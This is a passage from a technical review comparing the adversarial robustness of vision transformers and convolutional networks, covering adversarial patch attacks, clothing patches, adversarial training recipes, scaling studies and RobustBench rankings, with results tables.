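Large projection weights, a high dimension $d$ and inputs with a mean far from zero therefore all make the attack easier, as the simulations also showed. With $w$, $\mu$ and ε equal to 1 and $d=64$, the score rises by about 8, which multiplies the token's exponential by about 3,000. A mean far from zero helps the attack because it makes the queries point in a common direction. If $\mu$ is zero, the sum is positive for about half the queries and negative for the rest, so a change that raises the token's score for some queries lowers it for others.

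Trained transformers meet these conditions. The normalisation layers before attention usually add learned offsets, so the inputs are not centred. In the first layer of ViT-B, the combined query and key projection can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training. But the conditions do not predict which network is weaker. DeiT-B has a larger factor, 175, yet it withstands the patches better than ViT-B.

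### Patches covering half a percent of the image

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images and a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the top left corner, aligned with one token. The patch covers 0.5% of a 224-pixel image and 0.17% of a 384-pixel one. The attacker had access to the model's weights and ran 250 PGD steps for each image. The last column adds the attention loss in its class-token form, which does not apply to a CNN.

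| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with momentum | Momentum and attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% | n/a |
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

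A patch covering 0.5% of the image can bring a ViT to 0% robust accuracy, although the small ViT-T was already at 0.1% under ordinary PGD. The attention loss made the most difference on ViT-B with 384-pixel inputs, where it reduced accuracy from 13.2% to 1.9%. On most of the other networks, momentum alone accounts for much of the drop, so much of the earlier overestimate of robustness would have come from weak optimisation of any kind. A random search without gradients left ViT-B at 49.8%, so a tester relying on it would have missed most of the weakness.

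All the transformers did worse than ResNet-50 with the patch in the corner, but that position favours the CNN. Moving the patch to the centre lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1%, while ViT-B's stayed near zero. DeiT-B with 384-pixel inputs kept 42.3% accuracy under the momentum attack with the patch in the centre, more than ResNet-50, although the patch covered a smaller share of its image. Targeted attacks, which try to force one chosen label, also gave mixed results. With momentum, they succeeded 38.9% of the time on ResNet-50, 75.2% on DeiT-B and only 4.7% on the 384-pixel DeiT-B. The attention loss did not consistently improve the targeted attacks.

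Lovisotto and colleagues also attacked DETR, an object detector that extracts image features with a ResNet and feeds them to a transformer. Researchers score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds, labels and locates objects correctly. The patch was 64 by 64 pixels, sat near the top left corner and covered less than 0.64% of each image. The score left out boxes that lay mostly on the patch, so it measures how much the patch harmed detection in the rest of the image.

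| DETR version | mAP without patch | Cross-entropy patch | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 base | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50 base, finer features | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-101 base | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101 base, finer features | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 |

Only one of the four DETR versions fell below 3 mAP, and the results come from 100 images. But a further experiment gives good evidence for the mechanism. In the ResNet-101 version, replacing the targeted token with its counterpart from the clean image raised mAP from 2.1 to 48.9. The same replacement raised mAP only from 31.8 to 33.4 against the cross-entropy patch. Nearly all of the additional damage therefore passed through a single token. The experiment included no purely convolutional detector, so it does not show whether DETR is weaker than one.

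### Patch-Fool and the density of the change

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, set out to find the kinds of perturbation that hurt transformers more than CNNs. Their attack picks the patch $p$ that receives the most attention and changes its pixels without limit to maximise

$$L(\theta,\tilde x,y)+\alpha\sum_{l,h,i}A^{lh}_{ip},$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered image. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and the second is the attention that all tokens give to the patch, added up over layers and heads. For CNNs, which have no attention weights, the group picked the patch where the gradient was largest and used cross-entropy alone.

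Fu and colleagues tested public DeiT and ResNet models on 2,500 ImageNet images. Under 20-step PGD at a radius of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 53.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 35.0%, a lead of 18.70 points for the transformer. Under a single adversarial patch, they reported that DeiT-S was 16.31 points less accurate than ResNet-50, though their detailed results (6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50) give a gap of 17.75 points. The transformer's lead under PGD may be somewhat high, since they also measured 51.9% accuracy for DeiT-S under AutoAttack at the same radius, while Shao and colleagues had found 30.2%.

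The reversal does not depend on the attention term. The 6.25% comes from a test that used only cross-entropy, and even with a randomly chosen patch, DeiT-S kept 7.4% and ResNet-50 kept 31.6%. The attention term matters more for the largest pair, DeiT-B and ResNet-152. They were almost level under cross-entropy, at 22.1% and 22.6%, and the attention term lowered DeiT-B to 19.0%.

Because this term uses attention weights after the softmax, it has the small-gradient problem described above. When Lovisotto and colleagues used it in their own attack, ViT-B kept 17.5%, compared with 0.1% under their loss on the scores. That comparison left out Patch-Fool's choice of patch and its optimiser, so it covers only the two losses, not the complete attacks.

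Two variants of Patch-Fool show when the ranking changes. Sparse Patch-Fool limits how many pixels can change, and Mild Patch-Fool limits how much each pixel can change.

| Change allowed | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of pixels, in one patch | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| 0.3% of pixels, in one patch | 26.8% | 30.7% |
| 0.5% of pixels, in one patch | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 0.5% of pixels, in 16 patches | 1.4% | 1.2% |
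| 0.5% of pixels, anywhere | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| One whole patch, up to 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| One whole patch, up to 32/255 | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| One whole patch, up to 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |

The transformer does better when the change is faint or scattered, and worse when it is strong and concentrated. Changing 0.5% of the pixels hurts both networks more when the changes are scattered over the image than when they fill one patch. Scattering hurts ResNet-50 far more, however, so the transformer does better in that case. A plausible reason is that scattered pixels, like a faint perturbation of the whole image, change each token only slightly, while a filled patch changes one token a lot and attention spreads the effect to the others.

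Adversarial training against small perturbations of 4/255 also gave some protection against patches. Under one patch, it raised the accuracy of the smallest DeiT from 4.0% to 22.5% and that of ResNet-18 from 12.7% to 23.5%. Under two patches, ResNet-18 had a clearer lead, with 11.6% accuracy compared with 6.3% for the DeiT.

### The same attack on networks with the same training

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 with exactly the same recipe as the DeiT models of similar size, to rule out differences in training. They ran the same cross-entropy patch attack, with no term for attention, on both families. They also applied natural corruptions such as blur and noise, at the highest strength, to randomly chosen patches. The table gives the fooling rate, which is the share of images a network misclassified after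 the patches were altered, among those both networks had originally classified correctly.

| Altered patches, out of 196 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| 32, natural corruption | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96, natural corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 196, natural corruption | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1, adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4, adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

The transformer handles corrupted patches better and adversarial patches worse, and self-attention may explain both results. In the attention maps, DeiT gave little weight to corrupted patches and kept most of its attention on the object, but adversarial patches attracted attention. Self-attention lets the model ignore uninformative parts of an image, but an attacker can also manipulate where the model attends.

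Results from other architectures support this account. One adversarial patch fooled the attention-free MLP-Mixer 31.4% of the time, about as often as it fooled ResNet-50. Swin was about as robust as the CNNs, although its windowed attention had given it no advantage over ViTs against faint perturbations.

*DRIFT* (2026) demonstrated attention capture outside image classification by placing a patch in the camera image of a robot-control model whose task involved a bowl. The patch covered 3.5% of the image tokens but received 28% to 33% of the attention from the word "bowl" in the first steps of a failed attempt at the task. Without the patch, the same region received 1.7%. Strong image compression largely blocked the attack on three groups of tasks, which suggests that the attack depended on fine detail.

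If attention causes the weakness, limiting how much attention one token can attract should help. Gu and colleagues divided the attention scores by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax, which spreads the weights more evenly. This made DeiT harder to fool with little loss of clean accuracy. Masked gradients probably don't explain the gain, because smaller scores make the softmax less saturated.

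In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead look for tokens with unusual statistics and apply randomly chosen transformations to them. They report accuracy within 2 to 3% of the clean level for ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer, under four existing patch attacks. None of those attacks was designed to defeat this defence, and Athalye and colleagues' experience with earlier defences is a reason to wait for tests against adaptive attacks before relying on these figures.

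### Whether tailored attacks make a fair comparison

A test of a transformer's robustness can reasonably use an attack designed around self-attention, because a real attacker may do the same. Ranking two model families is harder because it requires equally strong attacks on both. ResNet-50's 49.0% in the corner test is only an upper bound on its robustness, and moving the patch to the centre lowered the score by 18 points. An attack developed with as much effort against convolution might lower it further.

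Gu and colleagues largely answer this objection, because their main test didn't use an attention loss against either network and both networks had the same training. The attacker still had one advantage, which was that the patches lined up exactly with the transformer's grid. When the group placed the patches at random instead, the fooling rate for DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. That is still well above ResNet-50's 30.6%, so alignment explains a bit less than half of the gap between the two networks.

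For milder attacks, the result can still depend on training and patch position. With perturbations to a single patch limited to 8/255, Gu and colleagues fooled the smallest DeiT 11.2% of the time and ResNet-18 2.9% of the time. Fu and colleagues found the opposite order at the same limit, where the DeiT kept 57.6% accuracy and ResNet-18 kept 45.3%. The reversal could come from the difference in training, since Fu's group used a ResNet with ordinary CNN training, or from the choice of patch, since they attacked the most sensitive one in each image while Gu's group averaged over positions.

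The evidence that transformers are more vulnerable is therefore strongest for unrestricted patches on small networks, where they did worse whether or not the attack targeted attention. The evidence is weaker for large networks. DeiT-B and ResNet-152 were almost equally robust when the attack left out the attention term, and a DeiT-B with larger input images was more robust than ResNet-50 to a patch in the centre.

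### Clothing patches, simulated and printed

Most of these patches would not work in the physical world, because the attacker optimises each one for a single picture and inserts it at an exact position. When Gu and colleagues moved their patches sideways by one pixel, the patches fooled DeiT-S only about 0.3% of the time. Moving them 16 pixels, so that they lined up with a neighbouring token, gave a success rate of about 8%. A pattern on clothing has to work despite changes in position, size, angle and light, so researchers optimise it over many simulated views.

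Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, adapted such a method from convolutional person detectors to four ViT-B/16 models. They first fine-tuned each model to decide whether a picture showed a person. The attack success rate was the share of pictures of people that the model labelled "not a person" once the patch was present:

- 40.04% for a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k
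- 65.17% for DINOv3, a later version of the self-supervised DINO
- 66.40% for a ViT that Cools and colleagues describe as trained on ImageNet-1k
- 99.97% for the original DINO

The study simulated the patches, including creases in the fabric, and left printed tests to future work. It reports no CNN results on the same task, so the rates show that transformers can be vulnerable to this type of patch, but not that they are more vulnerable than CNNs. It also has no baseline with a plain or random patch. The patches took up 30% to 60% of the image size, enough to hide much of a person, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with the adversarial pattern. In one set of results, DINOv3 missed nearly a third of the people even without a patch.

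Cools and colleagues suggest that more pretraining data made the first ViT more resistant. Their comparison is weak evidence about scale because it rests on one pair of models and one random seed. The public version of the ViT with the 66.40% rate was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k before its training on ImageNet-1k, so the first ViT may not have had more pretraining data.

Researchers have printed and worn adversarial clothing, but mainly to test convolutional detectors. *Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch* (2024) describes a long-sleeved shirt aimed at YOLOv5, a convolutional detector, and filmed in two indoor and two outdoor scenes. For *BadPatch* (2024), 20 participants helped produce 1,131 photographs of nine printed T-shirts, and the physical results are also for a version of YOLOv5. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025)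 used printed clothes to compare defences for person detectors.

In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing the two families. They simulated camouflage clothing and tested it on ten detectors, including two transformer detectors derived from DETR. The average success rate was 86.2%. Against YOLOv5 it was 97.5%, compared with 12.8% for random camouflage, a kind of baseline the Cools study lacks. They also made the clothing and filmed people wearing it. It evaded detection more than 90% of the time from most angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The paper does not name the detector used in this test, so the result cannot be attributed to either family.

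A direct comparison would run a convolutional detector and a transformer detector on the same photographs of the same garments. The *BadPatch* photographs could be used for this without new printing. But if a garment were optimised against only one detector, the results on the other would mostly reflect how well the attack transfers, so a fair test would also need a second garment optimised against the transformer.

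## Architecture and size after adversarial training

Adversarial training raises the accuracy of both vision transformers and convolutional networks well above zero under attacks of radius 4/255, which leave ordinarily trained networks with almost no accuracy. Bai and colleagues' matched pair tied at 35.5%, but both networks were early designs trained on a short schedule. Singh and colleagues compared newer networks using a much stronger training recipe.

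### Convolution, attention and the first layer

They trained ConvNeXt-T (28.6 million parameters), ViT-S (22.1 million) and an intermediate design called isotropic ConvNeXt-S (22.3 million). ConvNeXt shrinks its feature maps in stages, as a ResNet does, while a ViT keeps the same grid of tokens throughout. Isotropic ConvNeXt has the ViT's constant grid and 16-pixel patches, but uses convolution instead of self-attention to mix information between patches. Comparing it with ViT-S therefore comes close to isolating the effect of self-attention.

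They also varied the stem, the part of the network that turns pixels into the first features. The convolutional stem replaces the ViT's single patch-to-token step with four small convolutions. Each one halves the grid's width and height, so the image still ends up as 14 by 14 tokens. ConvNeXt starts from patches only 4 pixels wide, so it needs only two convolutions. The new stem adds less than a million parameters to either network.

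All adversarial training used ImageNet and a two-step attack at 4/255. In the basic setting, the network starts from random weights and trains for 50 epochs with random cropping as the only augmentation. The full recipe makes three cumulative changes. It starts from weights from ordinary training on the same ImageNet images (clean pretraining), adds heavy augmentation such as RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix, and extends adversarial training to 300 epochs. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on 5,000 images.

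| Network | Basic setting | With clean pretraining | With heavy augmentation | With 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
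| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

With the convolutional stem, the training recipe adds 11.9 points for ConvNeXt-T and 13.7 points for ViT-S. The gap between the two networks is 3.2 points before the recipe and 1.4 after it, so training matters far more here than the choice of architecture family.

The two networks gain different amounts from each change to the training. Clean pretraining adds 9.9 points to ViT-S and 4.6 to ConvNeXt-T. Heavy augmentation then adds 5.3 points to ConvNeXt-T and nothing to ViT-S, and longer training adds 2.0 points to ConvNeXt-T and 4.1 to ViT-S. ViT-S trails before pretraining, leads by 2.1 points after it, and trails by 3.5 after augmentation. A comparison made right after pretraining would therefore have suggested that the transformer is more robust.

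These contributions depend on the order in which the steps were added. Singh and colleagues lengthened the training only after adding heavy augmentation, and they think that networks with a constant grid need the extra epochs before augmentation helps them. Some of the 4.1 points that ViT-S gains from longer training may therefore be due to the augmentation.

The stem adds only 0.5 points to ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy in the basic setting and 0.9 in the full recipe, compared with 2.6 and 4.1 for ViT-S. The 4.1-point gain may slightly overstate the stem's benefit, because the network with the stem got an extra 100 epochs of training on unaltered images before adversarial training began. No pretrained weights existed for networks with the stem, so the group started from those of the ordinary version.

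Self-attention makes little difference. ViT-S and isotropic ConvNeXt-S stay within 0.7 points of each other at every stage with the ordinary stem, though ViT-S ends 2.2 points ahead with the convolutional stem. ConvNeXt-T's lead over both suggests that shrinking the feature maps in stages helps more than convolution does, but ConvNeXt-T is also about a quarter larger.

The strength of the training attack explains only a small part of the results. ConvNeXt-T with the new stem reached 46.4% after 50 epochs of training with a one-step attack, compared with 47.5% with a two-step attack. At 300 epochs, going from two steps to three raised this from 49.5% to 50.2%.

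A later measurement found an even smaller gap between the two families. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports AutoAttack results for the two trained networks on a different sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. ConvNeXt-T scored 50.1% and ViT-S 49.5%, a difference of six images, and both had 73.4% clean accuracy. The gap was 3.3 points under 100-step PGD, a weaker attack, so relying on PGD would again have exaggerated the difference between architectures.

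### Attacks that the training left out

To test how far the protection extends beyond $\ell_\infty$, Singh and colleagues attacked their networks with an $\ell_2$ radius of 2 and an $\ell_1$ radius of 75. The $\ell_1$ length is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker at 4/255 can change all 150,528 values, but each by at most 4/255. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a radius of 75 can change 75 values from 0 to 1, and an $\ell_2$ attacker with a radius of 2 can do the same to four values. Training at 4/255 never includes such large changes to individual values.

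The table shows each model after its longest training with a two-step attack, which was 300 epochs for the small models and 250 for the Base models.

| Network | $\ell_\infty$ (trained against) | $\ell_2$ (unseen) | $\ell_1$ (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
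| ViT-S | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

The transformer generalises better to both unseen attacks, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$. Its lead is about two points among the small networks and grows to 7.2 points on $\ell_2$ and 8.7 points on $\ell_1$ among the Base ones, while ConvNeXt-B keeps a 1.5-point lead on the attack used in training. Self-attention probably doesn't explain the transformer's lead at the small size, since isotropic ConvNeXt-S lacks it and does about as well as ViT-S. The group trained no isotropic ConvNeXt at the Base size, so the cause of the larger gap there is unclear.

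For the small networks, the stem affects robustness more than the architecture family does. It raises accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks by 12.9 points for ViT-S and 10.4 for ConvNeXt-T, even though it barely changes ConvNeXt-T's result on the attack used in training. Singh and colleagues leave the reason open. The benefit is less reliable in larger networks. After 50 epochs, a ViT-B scored 31.2% under $\ell_1$ with the stem and 33.1% without it.

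### Why other recipes gave different advice

The researchers who first adapted adversarial training to transformers disagreed about augmentation. Bai and colleagues had increased it gradually over the first ten epochs. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, recommended removing nearly all of it. Their main network, trained from random weights, was XCiT, a transformer variant that also contains convolutions. With the usual transformer recipe, which includes heavy augmentation, the 26-million-parameter XCiT-S12 reached 28.7% robust accuracy at 4/255.

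They then raised the attack radius gradually from zero during the first ten epochs, which brought robust accuracy to 29.4%. Limiting data augmentation to crops, flips and colour changes brought it to 38.8%, and a tenfold increase in weight decay (a penalty on large weights) brought it to 41.8%. They also found that with this recipe the short attack used in training succeeded more often throughout, so the network learned from harder examples.

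The same recipe produced 37.9% for DeiT-S and 44.4% for ConvNeXt-T. The best network of about that size in Debenedetti and colleagues' own tests was therefore convolutional, although they present their work as evidence that switching from CNNs to transformers greatly improves robustness. Their improvement over older ResNets shows that newer designs and better training help, but it doesn't show that self-attention helps.

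Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, started from pretrained weights instead. They worked mainly at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Pretraining on clean images raised robust accuracy by about 16 points on average. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k gave no further improvement, and Singh and colleagues found the same on ImageNet.

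Whether training starts from random or pretrained weights also explains much of the disagreement about augmentation. A network with random weights has to learn to recognise objects from images that are both distorted by augmentation and perturbed by an attack. Under these conditions, training collapsed for ConvNeXt-T in Debenedetti and colleagues' experiments and for a ConvNeXt in Singh and colleagues'. A pretrained network can already recognise objects, and Mo and colleagues found that CutMix and MixUp helped a pretrained ViT-B on CIFAR-10, although RandAugment still hurt it.

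Other advice conflicts because the experiments differ:

- **Training length.** Mo and colleagues saw no benefit from extending adversarial training from 40 to 80 epochs, whereas all six networks in the ablation by Singh and colleagues improved between 50 and 300. CIFAR-10 and Imagenette are far smaller than ImageNet, so a network may exhaust them sooner.
- **Optimiser.** On CIFAR-10, ViT-B reached 49.1% with SGD and at most 46.8% with AdamW in Mo's tests, while SGD had weakened Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S. Mo's networks were pretrained and Bai's were not.
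- **Gradient clipping.** Mo's group capped the length of each weight update's gradient at 1. Without the cap, ViT-B and DeiT-S ended at 10%, which is guessing among ten classes. Swin-B lost less than half a point on CIFAR-10.

Which family ranks higher can depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues measured 49.0% for ResNet-50 and 44.0% for the smallest Swin, but on Imagenette the Swin led by 71.8% to 61.0%. They suggest that transformers are poorly suited to CIFAR-10's tiny images. However, they trained the transformers with the new recipe and the CNNs with a default one, so the Imagenette result does not isolate the effect of architecture.

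The training recipe can make a large difference to robustness within a single architecture. Swin-B, with 88 million parameters, reached 38.6% on ImageNet with the recipe of Mo's group, while two other groups' Swin-B networks scored 48.1% and 56.2% in the comparison by Singh and colleagues. These scores span more than 17 points, whereas the best ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B in that comparison differ by less than two.

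### A billion parameters and a billion images

Larger networks gain robustness with adversarial training. Across three sizes of XCiT, robust accuracy rose from 41.8% with 26 million parameters to 45.2% with 46 million and 47.6% with 104 million. The largest network needed a stronger training attack to reach 47.6%. When trained with a one-step attack, it reached only 43.8%, below the medium network, although it scored slightly higher than the medium network when evaluated with ten-step PGD.

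Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) went much further in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* with a method called AdvXL. To limit the computation needed for the attack steps, AdvXL does most of the training on small images, 112 or 84 pixels wide, with a weak attack of one or two steps. A much shorter second stage uses 224-pixel images and a three-step attack. Training ViT-B/16 at 112 pixels instead of 224 cut the computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only two points.

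Images from the web come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the image network learns to produce a matching vector even when an attacker has altered the image. Unlike adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP, this trains the image network adversarially from the start.

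The table separates some of the effects of size, data and training length. All the networks also trained on ImageNet. The number of images seen in the first stage includes repeats, and computation is relative to the first row. Robust accuracy is measured under 20-step PGD at 4/255, so AutoAttack would give lower values.

| Network | Additional data | Images seen | Computation | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
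| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 256 million | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
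| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Increasing model size without adding data soon stops helping. On ImageNet, going from the Base to the Huge model adds 2.4 points for eleven times the computation, and nearly all of that gain comes from the step to Large. With ImageNet-21k added, the Huge model beats the Large one by 2.2 points. More varied data helps even when the total number of images processed in training does not increase, raising ViT-L/16 from 54.7% to 56.1%. For roughly equal computation, the Large model trained on 400 million web images beats the Huge model trained on ImageNet-21k.

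Wang and colleagues finished training their two largest networks with a short stage on 336-pixel images, then tested them with AutoAttack. ViT-H/14 reached 69.8% accuracy under attack, and ViT-g/14, which has just over a billion parameters, reached 71.0%. Both had 83.9% accuracy on clean images. The best earlier result in their comparison was 59.6%, from a Swin-L with 197 million parameters and about a twelfth of the computation. ViT-g/14 also had 70.4% accuracy against the unseen $\ell_2$ attack and 46.7% against the $\ell_1$ attack, at the radii Singh's group used.

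This is the strongest evidence that scale can improve robustness, but all these networks were trained on adversarial images throughout. It shows that scale makes adversarial training more effective. The table doesn't include networks of the same size trained on the same data without adversarial training, so it doesn't show whether scale helps on its own.

The ranking of the architectures also changed with scale. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B led ViT-B/16 by 54.2% to 52.5%, but when Wang and colleagues added LAION-400M, ViT-L/16 led ConvNeXt-L by 62.2% to 58.5%. The 112-pixel training images may have favoured the ViT, because a network that shrinks its feature maps in stages ends with very small ones when the input is small. The group could not train Swin on these images because its last feature map was smaller than its attention window.

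### A predicted ceiling on CIFAR-10

AdvXL's results show no levelling off, but they cover only a few combinations of size and data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran a systematic study on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They adversarially trained eight WideResNets, which are ResNets with more filters per layer, with 6 to 316 million parameters. The training images came from generative models, which can supply far more than the 50,000 in the original training set. They trained each network on 5 to 100 million of these images.

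They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For synthetic images as good as real ones, one of them is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E .$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. $E$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. Worse synthetic images raise $E$ and change how much each additional image helps. With good images, the best way to use more compute is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate.

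The formula was useful at practical model sizes. The previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, had 70.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The fit implied that this network was too large for the amount of data used to train it. A 79-million-parameter WideResNet-82-8, trained on more data with the same amount of computation, reached 71.6%. A WideResNet-94-16 trained with more computation then set a record of 73.7%, with 93.7% clean accuracy.

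Far beyond those sizes, the fitted curve for robust accuracy rises slowly and levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. Their record network needed a little over $10^{21}$, so the estimate extends the curve by nearly nine orders of magnitude, and small errors in the exponents would change the result enormously. The estimate also assumes today's training methods, and the group presents it as a reason to look for more efficient ones.

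A small experiment with people separately supports the 90% ceiling. Three members of the research team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record network, and averaged about 64%. Assuming they would have classified the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5%. At 8/255, an attack on a robust network sometimes changes what a 32 by 32 picture appears to show. The group judged 727 of the images invalid for this reason. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

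So part of the apparent failure is due to the test. The human figure is still only a rough guide, because there were few participants and no one optimised the attacks against them. The ceiling may also be specific to CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues did not test larger images, transformers or the smaller radius of 4/255 that is usual on ImageNet.

### The RobustBench rankings

RobustBench is the standard public ranking of robust image classifiers. It tests each network with AutoAttack and also accepts attacks from outside researchers that lower a network's score. The field has moved slowly by this measure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 RobustBench models, found in July 2026 that the newest dated from 2024.

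The table shows leading entries from the list of downloadable models that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with their *RobustBench* software. The perturbation radius is 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so results on the two datasets are not comparable.

| Dataset and rank | Network | Parameters | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1 | Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | 197 million | 78.6% | 59.7% |
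| ImageNet, 2 | Swin-L | 197 million | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet, 3 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 197 million | 78.8% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, 5 | ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | about 365 million | 93.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 93.1% | 71.6% |
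| CIFAR-10, 43 | XCiT-L12 | 104 million | 91.7% | 57.6% |

The size of WideResNet-94-16 is extrapolated from the two shallower networks of the same width in Bartoldson's study. MIMIR is a training method in which the network fills in hidden parts of images. The second and fifth ImageNet entries come from the same research group and are almost the same size, so they make a fairly clean comparison of a transformer with a CNN, and they differ by 1.1 points. On CIFAR-10, the best transformer ranks 43rd, 16 points behind the leader, though it was trained without a large synthetic dataset.

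The two available versions of the ranking disagree about MeanSparse. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modifies an adversarially trained network to remove small deviations of its internal features from their average. The paper reports records of 62.1% on ImageNet and 75.3% on CIFAR-10, which Bunzel lists as the leading scores. Croce and colleagues list 58.9% and 73.1%, slightly below the same networks' scores without the modification.

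A stronger attack is a likely explanation for the lower figures, because MeanSparse erases small deviations, which can also erase the gradients that an attacker uses. If the lower figures are right, MeanSparse adds no robustness. Until the discrepancy is resolved, it is safer to list the unmodified networks at the top of each table.

Neither version of the ImageNet ranking includes AdvXL, whose 71.0% would put it far ahead of every model listed. AdvXL used over a billion additional images, while 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel counted used none.

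### The accuracy given up

Adversarial training improves a network's accuracy under attack but lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training is at the bottom of the ImageNet ranking, with 76.5% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the same list has 35.0% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 12.5 points lower, at 64.0%.

Bunzel measured this loss of clean accuracy across the whole ranking by comparing each robust network with an ordinarily trained one. The average loss relative to a network with the same or a similar architecture was 8.5 points on ImageNet, 7.6 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The best ordinary classifier of any kind scores 91.0% on ImageNet, and the robust models averaged 17.9 points below it. The ten most robust ImageNet models averaged 13.1 points below it.

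The architecture-matched figures are approximate. Bunzel took the reference accuracies from published sources with differing training recipes and used a related architecture for about half of the 186 models, although all the ImageNet matches were direct. One robust ImageNet model scored 0.4 points higher than its reference, probably because the reference was trained with an outdated recipe. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided some of this problem by training the same three XCiT networks both normally and adversarially. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 8.0, 7.7 and 8.9 points, from the smallest network to the largest, so a fourfold increase in parameters did not reduce the drop.

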